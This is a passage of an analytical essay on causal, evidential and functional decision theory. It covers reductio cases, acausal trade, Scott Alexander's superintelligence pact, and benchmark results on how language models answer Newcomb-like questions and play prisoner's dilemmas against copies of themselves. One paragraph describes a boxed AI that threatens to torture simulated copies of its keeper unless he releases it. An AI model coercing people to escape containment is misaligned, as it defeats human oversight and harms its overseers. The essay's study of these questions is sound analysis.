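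Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone copies Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The punishment depends only on what agents do, but Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories may win. It seems wrong to hold this against FDT. A proper comparison would put a CDT agent in a matching game against a copy of itself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for translating problems this way. MacAskill thinks that success in a class of problems nobody can define is weak evidence for a theory.

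MacAskill also complains that their paper uses "gets the most utility" in three senses. Sometimes it means what followers of a theory gain over their lives, sometimes their average result if they faced one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes what they would have gained in situations they are not in. These measures can favour different theories. Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT beats FDT by one of them in the smoking lesion problem, because evidential decision theorists smoke less and so tend to be healthier.

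That last claim doesn't hold if the lesion is equally common among followers of each theory. Suppose 1,000 people follow EDT, 1,000 follow FDT, and 200 in each group have the lesion. With the cancer rates in the original problem, 206 in each group get cancer. The followers of FDT also enjoy smoking, which is worth $1,000 to each, so as a group they are $1,000,000 better off. EDT's followers would be healthier only if the lesion made people less likely to adopt EDT, and in that case following EDT would indicate good health without causing it.

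One could run the same comparison for any scenario by assigning theories to people at random and seeing who does best. In Newcomb's problem, the groups assigned to EDT and FDT would get rich, because the predictor would respond to what they were going to do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related test, in which a follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments. One is to take a single box, and it takes effect before the prediction. The other is not to smoke. She will eagerly accept the first and refuse the second, since only the first will make her better off.

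This is a reasonable way to compare theories, but it measures how good it is to be disposed to follow a theory, not whether the acts the theory recommends are rational.

### Acts, dispositions and the design of an agent

MacAskill illustrates the distinction with chess. Under the rules, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can specify what makes an act rational without being a good procedure for making decisions. He thinks CDT and EDT are theories of rational acts, while most of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about riches concern procedures.

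The best decision procedure also depends on the world a person lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill would hope that his child followed anything else. In the actual world, he would not want her to calculate by any of the three theories, because nobody could do the calculations at every moment. He is glad to rely on rules of thumb himself.

The same case can therefore raise three questions. In Schwarz's $1 blackmail case, they are what the victim should do now, what sort of person it would have been best to be, and what sort of agent an engineer should build. Someone can consistently answer that the victim should pay, but that it would have been better to be a person who refuses and that an engineer should build an agent that refuses.

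People often answer one of these questions when their opponents have asked another. Schwarz asked what the victim in the $1 case should do now. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a LessWrong post defending FDT, responds with a question about dispositions: which theory would you want to run, given that you might meet such a blackmailer? Schmied quotes Paul Christiano's view that much of the disagreement is semantic and comes from different ideas about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean.

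Demski doesn't think the questions can be separated so neatly. In his comments on MacAskill's post, he argues that the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should select the best acts. If followers of CDT or EDT could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theory, while a follower of FDT would keep FDT. Demski counts this against CDT and EDT. But a causal decision theorist can answer that it is sometimes rational to make yourself irrational, for instance by taking a pill that makes you immune to threats, and that the pill's benefits don't show that your actions under its influence are rational.

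The riches argument refutes CDT as a theory of acts only if rational acts are the ones that come from the most profitable disposition. Bomb bears on FDT as a theory of what an agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as such a theory, so they can't dismiss the case by saying that they were only designing an agent. But Bomb doesn't refute the claim that FDT is a good design for an agent, since hardly any agent built that way would ever find a bomb.

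### Reactions to remote cases

Even if everyone agrees on the question, people's reactions to a case may be unreliable. Lewis noted that some philosophers dismissed Newcomb's problem as a "goofball" case. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, took it seriously for decades. In 1983 he said that one might see it as a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. By 2004 he no longer thought it was a genuine decision problem, and compared it to the staircase in M. C. Escher's print, which seems to keep climbing but ends where it began.

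Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, locates the illusion in the agent's belief that she is playing against the predictor. The predictor only mirrors her own decision, so she is in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma against herself. To work out what the predictor has done, she has to know what she will decide, which is what she was trying to work out. Slezak concludes that there is no right number of boxes to take. He compares the problem to Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise. He says that nobody tries to reconcile Zeno's conclusion with the physics of running, and that people should likewise stop looking for a plausible mechanism behind the prediction.

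This diagnosis depends on treating the predictor's power as supernatural. Slezak even objects when other philosophers suggest ordinary ways the predictor might make forecasts. But Newcomb's problem and the adversarial offer both work even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and a person who has noticed someone's habits might be that accurate. Jeffrey's comparison may suit a perfect predictor, but it gives little reason to dismiss cases that work with a mediocre one.

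*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another LessWrong post, more broadly calls the cases that separate CDT from EDT "hazardous" places to rely on raw intuition. It describes a man falling from the Empire State Building and a theory called Floating Decision Theory, which tells him, as he passes the fifth floor, to choose to float gently to the ground. Floating would certainly be better than falling, but it isn't a real option, so the advice doesn't count in the theory's favor. The post argues that Newcomb's problem has a similar flaw, because we must treat both choices as open while assuming that the agent will do what the predictor foresaw. One reader replied that a decision theory only has to choose among the options it is given, so if the man really could float, he should.

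Intuitions about extreme cases may also be unreliable. In daily life, a choice that goes with a good outcome usually helps to cause it, and a person who sees a bomb can safely ignore how it got there. People may react the same way to a thought experiment in which neither is true. They also have little feeling for the difference between one chance in a million and one in a trillion trillion. But thought experiments deliberately separate things that usually go together, much as a physicist might use a vacuum to study falling bodies without air resistance, and a theory meant to cover every choice has to cover the unusual ones too.

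Redescribing an extreme case is a useful check. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turns Bomb into a ransomware attack. Criminals can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but attacking a company that refuses to pay costs them money and attracts the police, so they attack only companies they expect to pay. Once in a trillion trillion times they misjudge, and a company with a policy of refusing loses its data. The post compares this to games in which a player accepts a loss in one situation to gain in all the others.

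Refusing to pay the criminals seems much less mad than taking the box with the bomb, so part of the reaction to Bomb comes from its details. But the new version also adds considerations that MacAskill had carefully excluded, since a company usually has a reputation to protect and may be attacked again. If it were closing down tomorrow and nobody would hear what it did, paying $100 to recover its data would look sensible again. Bomb therefore only partly passes this test, and the adversarial offer does better. Paying $1 for a box worth 75 cents seems just as foolish as paying $1,000 for one worth $750, and it would seem no wiser if the seller were a computer program that had studied how the buyer plays rock-paper-scissors.

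It also matters whose reactions count. Bentham's Bulldog appeals to the experts, and first wrote that only one academic decision theorist accepts FDT, meaning Ben Levinstein, who had co-written a paper defending it. The blogger later learned that Levinstein doesn't accept it and changed the number to zero. Yet students new to decision theory often like something close to FDT, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks its supporters need to explain why training puts people off. A LessWrong commenter replied to the post that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a good number of them accept some form of FDT.

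If nearly all specialists reject a theory, that is some evidence against it. But they still disagree about the original Newcomb's problem after half a century, so their training hasn't given them a shared sense of which verdicts in this area are absurd.

### Comparing a theory with its rivals

Levinstein and Soares offer cases that they think should be "uncontroversially fatal" to both CDT and EDT. Schwarz knows of no case in which a properly stated CDT gives a verdict he would call problematic, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed would say the same about EDT. If Schwarz is right about himself and Ahmed, it will be hard to find a case that everyone regards as fatal.

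In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that causal decision theorists can't have all the verdicts they want. His result covers every theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent does it and then averaging over the outcomes. This includes EDT and the main versions of CDT, which differ in how they suppose the act.

The proof uses two cases adapted from Ahmed. In both, an agent thinks a deterministic theory of physics, D, is probably true. She can raise her hand or keep it down, and she knows her choice does not affect the laws of nature or the distant past.

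1. She cares only about answering correctly whether D is true. Raising her hand means "yes" and keeping it down means "no". Since D is probably true, it seems obvious that she should raise it.
2. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She would greatly like H to be true, and would slightly prefer to keep her hand down. Since she can't affect whether H is true, this is Newcomb's problem again, and a causal decision theorist should say that she keeps her hand down.

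Write P↑ for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ for those on the supposition that she doesn't. The first verdict requires

P↑(D) > P↓(not D)

The second has to hold however small her preference for keeping her hand down, so it requires

P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H)

If D is true and she raises her hand, then H is true, so P↑(H) is at least P↑(D). If H is true and she keeps her hand down, then D must be false, so P↓(not D) is at least P↓(H). Putting these together gives

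P↑(D) > P↓(not D) ≥ P↓(H) ≥ P↑(H) ≥ P↑(D)

This says that P↑(D) is greater than itself, which is impossible. So no theory of this kind gives both verdicts.

An evidential decision theorist can give up the second verdict without regret. A causal decision theorist has to give up one of the two, deny that the cases are genuine decisions, or find a different kind of theory. Elga thinks each option is viable but has difficulties, and he wishes he didn't have to choose. If one unwelcome verdict were enough to refute a theory, most causal decision theorists would have to abandon theirs.

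An objection therefore has more force when a rival avoids the problem. XOR blackmail meets this condition because CDT and FDT both tell the homeowner to keep her money. MacAskill's objection that FDT is discontinuous does not meet it. In his example, a physical process makes some people one-boxers and also determines whether the opaque box is full. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually became more like a predictor reasoning about the agent, a tiny change would at some point switch FDT's recommendation to one box, which MacAskill finds implausible. Demski answers that CDT has similar jumps. If a coin decides which of two causal structures an agent is in, a small change in the coin's bias can reverse what CDT recommends, even if everything that matters to EDT stays the same.

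### Whether any decision theory is the right one

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which theory is best. It compares the debate to an argument about the best programming language. The post lists eight interpretations of the natural way to rank theories, which is by their results, and they don't all favour the same theory.

If we imagine a miracle that overrides an agent's programming at the moment of choice, taking both boxes is better, because the miracle doesn't change the prediction. If we ask which actual people do best, the answer is those who act as EDT recommends. If we ask which programmers write the most successful agents, the answer depends on what those agents will encounter. The post argues that there is little left to debate once someone has chosen one of these questions.

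One reader compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists thought about substances in different ways, and none might have seemed best until chemists found one that was far more accurate and useful. Another reader objected that this comparison works only if the aim is to make something useful, such as a successful agent. People who argue about whether evidential reasoning requires them to cooperate with distant civilisations seem to think there is a fact about what is rational, beyond what is useful.

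If the anti-realist is right, only some reductios lose their force. Bomb relies on people judging that an act is irrational, and a defender of FDT can say that she means something else by "irrational". The adversarial offer relies less on such a judgement, because the buyer can see that he has overpaid without first settling what rationality is.

### Cutting off a leg for no benefit

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a case that tests all six conditions. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your leg for no benefit. He wakes you if he predicts you would, and otherwise leaves you asleep. His forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for you. You have now been awake for thirty years.

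The post gives no payoffs, so let waking be worth 100, losing the leg cost 20, and sleeping forever be worth 0. If a million people would cut off their legs and another million would refuse, the results are as follows:

| | Would cut | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Sleep forever | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Lose a leg | 999,000 | 0 |
| Average value | 79.92 | 0.1 |

FDT recommends cutting. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because someone who is already awake gains nothing by losing a leg and gets no further evidence that she is awake. In general, if p is the predictor's accuracy, W the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg, FDT recommends cutting when

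p(W − L) > (1 − p)W

With W at 100 and L at 20, this is true whenever p is above about 56%. At 99.9% accuracy, FDT recommends cutting unless losing the leg would cancel nearly all the value of waking up.

So FDT entails the verdict if the simulation runs the agent's own decision procedure. Bentham's Bulldog, who elsewhere denies that FDT has any implications for imperfect simulations, has to grant this for the sake of argument. The description has one gap, which is easily filled by requiring the 99.9% accuracy to hold separately for people who would cut off a leg and people who would refuse. Otherwise, if only one person in 10,000 would cut, a predictor who always forecasts a refusal would be right 99.99% of the time and never wake anybody.

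Because the predictor simulates the sleeper, it is harder to tell whether FDT is to blame for the recommendation to cut. An agent holding the saw may be the simulation, and if she cares about the real person, even CDT can recommend cutting. Suppose she expects to cut, so she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, cutting causes the real person to wake, which is worth 80 even after the loss of the leg. If she is real, cutting loses 20. The expected gain from cutting is about 30. If she instead expects to refuse, she is almost certainly the simulation, since a real person who would refuse hardly ever wakes, and the expected gain is higher. A critic who wants to blame FDT should therefore have the predictor scan the sleeper's brain instead of simulating her, because CDT then recommends refusing while FDT still recommends cutting.

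The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard because the predictor doesn't care why anyone would cut off a leg. He also wakes a follower of CDT who would do it to keep a religious vow. Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that someone who is already awake can't control whether she wakes.

The verdict seems less absurd in other settings. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is good at reading intentions finds a man dying in the desert. She takes him to the city only if she foresees that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Here too the benefit comes before the sacrifice and depends on a forecast, and FDT recommends paying. Paying doesn't seem mad, but the driver gains from it and has earned the man's gratitude, whereas nobody gains from a severed leg. The size of the sacrifice also matters. If the predictor woke only people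 who would shave their heads thirty years later, FDT's advice would seem odd but hardly shocking, although the arguments on both sides would be the same.

FDT's rivals do badly by a different measure, because almost everyone who would refuse to cut off her leg sleeps forever. This doesn't show that refusing is irrational for the few who wake, but it means a critic can't reject FDT by pointing to its terrible results. Before falling asleep, a follower of CDT would take a drug that made her cut off her leg thirty years later, because it would raise her expected value from 0.1 to 79.92.

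The leg case is in some ways a better test of FDT than Bomb. A defender can't say the bad outcome almost never happens, because 999,000 out of a million followers lose a leg. The case also avoids the regress of fathers and grandfathers in Schwarz's case about having children. But these followers have had thirty years of life because of what they were going to do, while the agent who takes the box with the bomb gets nothing in return. The leg case is therefore closer to leaving $1,000 in a transparent box after seeing the million. Someone who thinks a benefit already received can't be a reason to accept a loss in return will conclude that FDT is false. FDT's supporters reject that principle, and they have to accept that the agent should give up the leg even though she has had thirty years to think it over and nothing will happen to her if she refuses.

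## What absurd consequences show about predictions of superintelligence

Someone who thinks it absurd to cut off a leg for no benefit has a reason to reject FDT, because a theory of rational choice fails if its advice is unacceptable. But that alone is no reason to doubt that a superintelligence would do it, since a prediction fails only if the predicted event doesn't happen. For example, a philosopher who considers one-boxing irrational can still correctly predict that about three in ten of her colleagues will choose it.

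The two tests are connected if someone expects a superintelligence to follow whichever decision theory is correct, because evidence that FDT is false is then also evidence that the superintelligence won't follow it. But a machine could be brilliant at engineering and strategy while following a theory that leads to bad choices only in situations it rarely faces. Its training may also have given it that theory for reasons unrelated to whether the theory is correct.

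### From advice to conduct

Suppose a theory recommends an act in some scenario. To predict that a superintelligence will perform the act, one also has to show that it follows the theory, that its goals make the act worthwhile, that it holds the beliefs the argument depends on, and that it faces the scenario. The probability that the act comes about in this way is the product of the probabilities of these four conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold.

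Take the prediction that a paperclipper will spare a primitive civilisation because a superintelligence in another universe will make paperclips in return. With purely illustrative figures, the calculation goes like this:

| Condition | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a theory that recommends acausal trade | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| It cares about paperclips in other universes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
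| It is confident enough that a partner exists and will pay | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| It has such a civilisation at its mercy and no better offer | 0.7 | 0.084 |

No single figure is low enough to seem dismissive, yet the result is only 8.4%. The result is also sensitive to small changes, since raising every figure by 0.1 doubles it to 16.8% and lowering every figure by 0.1 cuts it to 3.6%.

Multiplying the probabilities can instead give too low an answer if the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose someone gives each of the four conditions a 50% chance, but only because she is unsure whether AIs will take such arguments seriously. If they do, she expects all four conditions to hold. She should then give the four together a 50% chance, rather than the 6% she would get by treating them as independent.

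A low product also doesn't show that the act is unlikely, since the AI might do the same thing for another reason. If the paperclipper has a 5% chance of sparing the civilisation when the argument from trade fails, the total probability is 0.084 + 0.916 × 0.05, or about 13%.

### Scott Alexander's argument for something like God

The blogger Scott Alexander once took this kind of reasoning nearly to its limit. He published the argument on a day that was both April Fools' Day and Passover, which let him say he was only joking. The argument combines five ideas.

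One is acausal trade, which he illustrates with two prisoner's dilemma players who each consult a perfect simulation of the other's brain to check that the other will keep a deal.

Another is the value handshake, a bargain between superintelligences that do meet. Suppose a paperclip-maker would have a 60% chance of winning a war against a thumbtack-maker. The two could instead merge into one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60:40 mix. If a war over 100 galaxies would destroy 20 of them, fighting would give the paperclip-maker 48 galaxies and the thumbtack-maker 32 on average, while merging would give them 60 and 40.

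Counterfactual mugging gives the strong a reason to help the weak. A rich man can give to a poor man because the poor man would have done the same if their positions were reversed.

Simulation capture, an idea Alexander takes from Stuart Armstrong, puts an ordinary person in Dr. Evil's position. An AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it made a million conscious copies of him five minutes ago and that all of them are hearing this message. He is probably one of the copies, and the AI says it will torture them unless he lets it out.

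The remaining idea is Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every coherent mathematical structure exists as a universe and that simpler ones exist to a greater degree.

Alexander combines them as follows. In many universes, a superintelligence arises and takes control. These superintelligences can work out what the simplest universes contain, and so can trade with one another acausally. Merging their values is more efficient than making separate deals, so every sane superintelligence joins a single pact. The strong members agree to give the weak ones equal weight, because they might have been weak themselves. The pact therefore maximises the total utility of everyone in it, which is what utilitarians think morality requires. It can also offer an afterlife by simulating people at the moment they die. The result is an all-knowing being, identical to the moral law, that watches how people behave and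 may reward them.

The claim that every sane superintelligence would join is doubtful. Superintelligences in different universes can't fight, so a merger doesn't save them from a war. It helps only if each can produce what the other wants more efficiently than the other can. If one wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and each universe could yield 100 units of either, an even merger leaves both with the 100 they would have had anyway. If the paperclipper's universe could instead yield 300 units of thumbtacks, and the thumbtack-maker's 300 of paperclips, swapping would triple what each gets. A superintelligence that cares only about its own universe gains nothing in either case.

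The step from the pact to morality is the weakest. Suppose a strong member controls 90 galaxies and a weak one controls 10. Weighting by strength gives them 90 and 10 galaxies' worth of what they want, and equal weighting gives them 50 each. A superintelligence that didn't yet know which it would be could expect 50 under either rule. So unless extra galaxies are worth less to it the more it has, it has no reason to prefer equal weights, even if it is updateless. Counterfactual mugging is different because the possible prize is far larger than the payment. Alexander says only that the members might choose equal weights, but his conclusion holds only if they do.

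Even equal weights wouldn't make the pact the moral law, because its members are only the superintelligences, not everyone who can suffer. If nine in ten of them want paperclips, the pact will mostly make paperclips. Alexander gives three reasons why the pact would still give weight to mortals' interests: some members inherit altruistic values from their makers, a young species may one day build a member that bargains on its behalf, and mortals who follow the pact may count as provisional members. These reasons might give mortals some influence, but they don't make the pact the moral law.

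An absurd conclusion doesn't show which premise of an argument is false. Suppose someone thinks the argument needs five independent premises and gives each a probability of 70%, so that the probability of all five being true is about 17%. If the absurd conclusion makes her certain that at least one is false, her probability for each falls only to 64%. If she had instead given one premise 30% and the other four 95%, the doubtful one would fall to 7% and the others only to 93%. The absurd conclusion mostly confirms the suspicions she already had, so she has to examine the premises separately to find out which are false.

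Alexander's readers blamed different premises. One rejected any argument that abandons causation, arguing that punching a billion copies of him would never give him a bloody lip. Another blamed the idea that copying a mind divides its consciousness, since a replica on the Moon would then instantly halve the consciousness of the person on Earth, apparently faster than light could travel. That objection applies only to the afterlife, and the pact could still work without one. A religious reader might not find the conclusion absurd.

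### Rewriting one's own decision theory

Alexander's scenario requires its superintelligences to follow a decision theory that recommends acausal trade. Some people think this is nearly guaranteed, because they expect any sufficiently capable agent to rewrite itself to follow such a theory.

CDT often recommends that an agent rewrite itself. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Tuesday that a perfect predictor may scan it on Wednesday and then offer it Newcomb's boxes. Rewriting itself to take one box would raise its winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. If rewriting costs $100, it is worthwhile if the chance of the scan is above about one in 10,000.

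But the CDT agent has no reason to change how it treats a predictor who scanned it on Monday, just as the AI trader had no reason to rewrite itself once the researcher had its original code. It therefore turns itself into a hybrid, sometimes called "Son of CDT", which cooperates only with predictors who examine its new code. FDT differs from this hybrid because it recommends taking one box whichever version of the code the predictor examined.

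The decision theory an AI starts with can still determine what it does after rewriting itself. An AI that started with CDT would not rewrite itself to carry out Roko's punishments, because the people it would punish made their choices before it could rewrite anything. It also would not join Alexander's pact, because a superintelligence in another universe can't observe the change and respond to it. It would have a causal reason to join only if it thought it might be in a simulation run by another member.

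Designers who accept causal decision theory (CDT) don't have to build an AI that follows it, because which acts are rational is a separate question from which agent to build. So even a successful philosophical argument for CDT wouldn't show that future AIs will follow it.

### What language models choose

Today's language models provide some evidence about the decision theory an AI might start with. In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model can reason about predictors and copies. Random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

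Models now find the questions with correct answers easy. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The index leaves out the attitude questions because a model can know what EDT recommends without agreeing with it. Developers are interested in these attitudes because decision-theoretic reasoning may affect how future AIs choose to deal with copies of themselves, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains.

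More capable models tend to favor EDT over CDT. The correlation between capability and preference for EDT is about 0.8 across all the models tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's and 0.55 among OpenAI's. EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions, so the results seldom show which of the two a model favors. When asked directly which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT 100 times out of 100. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal poll on LessWrong, found that all the major models take one box. It suggests that they may have picked up this view from people who write about decision theory online.

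These answers are less reliable than the scores make them look. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper went through the 33 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and found that 16 didn't cleanly measure its attitude. In one, an assistant notices that a program will teach an AI to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily agree with it. On 13 of the other questions, Opus 4.7 disagreed with both EDT and FDT. One had the structure of the smoking lesion problem, and Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Wording can also change a model's answer. In another test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

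Training can also change a model's attitude without anyone intending it. Suppose a model repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Developers score each attempt against the other attempts and reinforce those that do better than average. If a share c of the others cooperate, cooperating scores

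c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1

and defecting scores 2c. Defecting is always better by 1, so training encourages it until every copy defects and gets 0 instead of 1. In an experiment with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, this training made the model 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. Commercial training is much more varied, so the effect there could be far smaller.

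Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested choices instead of opinions. They had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They collected ten choices at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Otherwise the results were as follows:

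| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, which each model reaches at a similarity of 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0%, even for an identical player |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

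The six models in the top row behave roughly as an evidential reasoner would. Let b be the probability that the other player will switch if the model does. With the payoffs above, switching from cooperation to defection yields 2(1 − b) on average. When b is above 1/2, this is less than the 1 from cooperating. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their game. The models' written reasoning was also mostly about their own payoffs, and rarely about the good of both players.

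Yet some models cooperated for no good reason. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. An agent that really followed EDT would care whether the score was evidence about the other player's choice.

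A model's answers are weak evidence about how it would act, and weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Nothing was at stake in these games, and a model may recognise a textbook puzzle and repeat the answer it has read. It might reason differently during a long task, where nobody has labelled the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Later training can also change its attitude, as it did Kimi's. The results count against the assumption that advanced AIs will follow CDT by default, but they bear on only one of the four conditions. They don't show what a superintelligence would want or whether it would believe that distant partners exist.

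### When opposite scenarios cancel out

The condition about beliefs raises the same problem as Pascal's wager and the basilisk, which is that opposite scenarios may cancel out. To allow for rewards and punishments of different sizes, let p be the probability that someone will reward the act with a benefit R, q the probability that someone will punish it with a loss S, and k what the act costs. It is worthwhile only if

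pR − qS > k

Only the difference an act makes matters. If someone thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a future AI will torture her whatever she does, the belief is unpleasant but gives her no reason to do anything.

The two scenarios cancel exactly when every reason to expect one is an equally good reason to expect the other and the stakes are the same. This is nearly true of a god or an AI about which nobody knows anything. But not knowing which probability is larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and even a small difference matters when the stakes are large enough. Suppose the probabilities p and q are 12% and 11%, and the stakes R and S are both ten times the cost of the act. The expected benefit is then a tenth of the cost, so the difference between p and q can be ignored. If R and S are a billion times the cost, the same difference makes the expected benefit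 ten million times the cost.

Sometimes there are good reasons to give one side more weight. Someone may have a motive to offer the reward or may have publicly promised it, as in the two simulation proposals. One scenario may also require fewer coincidences than the other. An agent that reliably ignores threats but accepts good offers can expect more offers than threats.

The question hardly matters in Alexander's case, because his superentity asks people only to be good. If an equally probable rival punished goodness, the two incentives would cancel, and people would still have their ordinary reasons for being good.

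Predicting what a superintelligence will do is harder than deciding what to do ourselves, because its choice depends on its own probabilities and it may know more than we do. Suppose we think the AI is equally likely to reach either of two conclusions: a 30% chance of simulators who reward mercy and a 10% chance of simulators who punish it, or the reverse. We would average these to 20% each and conclude that the scenarios cancel out. But if the reward and the punishment are each ten times as large as what the AI gives up by showing mercy, it will show mercy in the first case and not in the second. We should then expect mercy with 50% probability, even though the same uncertainty would give us no reason to show mercy if the choice were ours.
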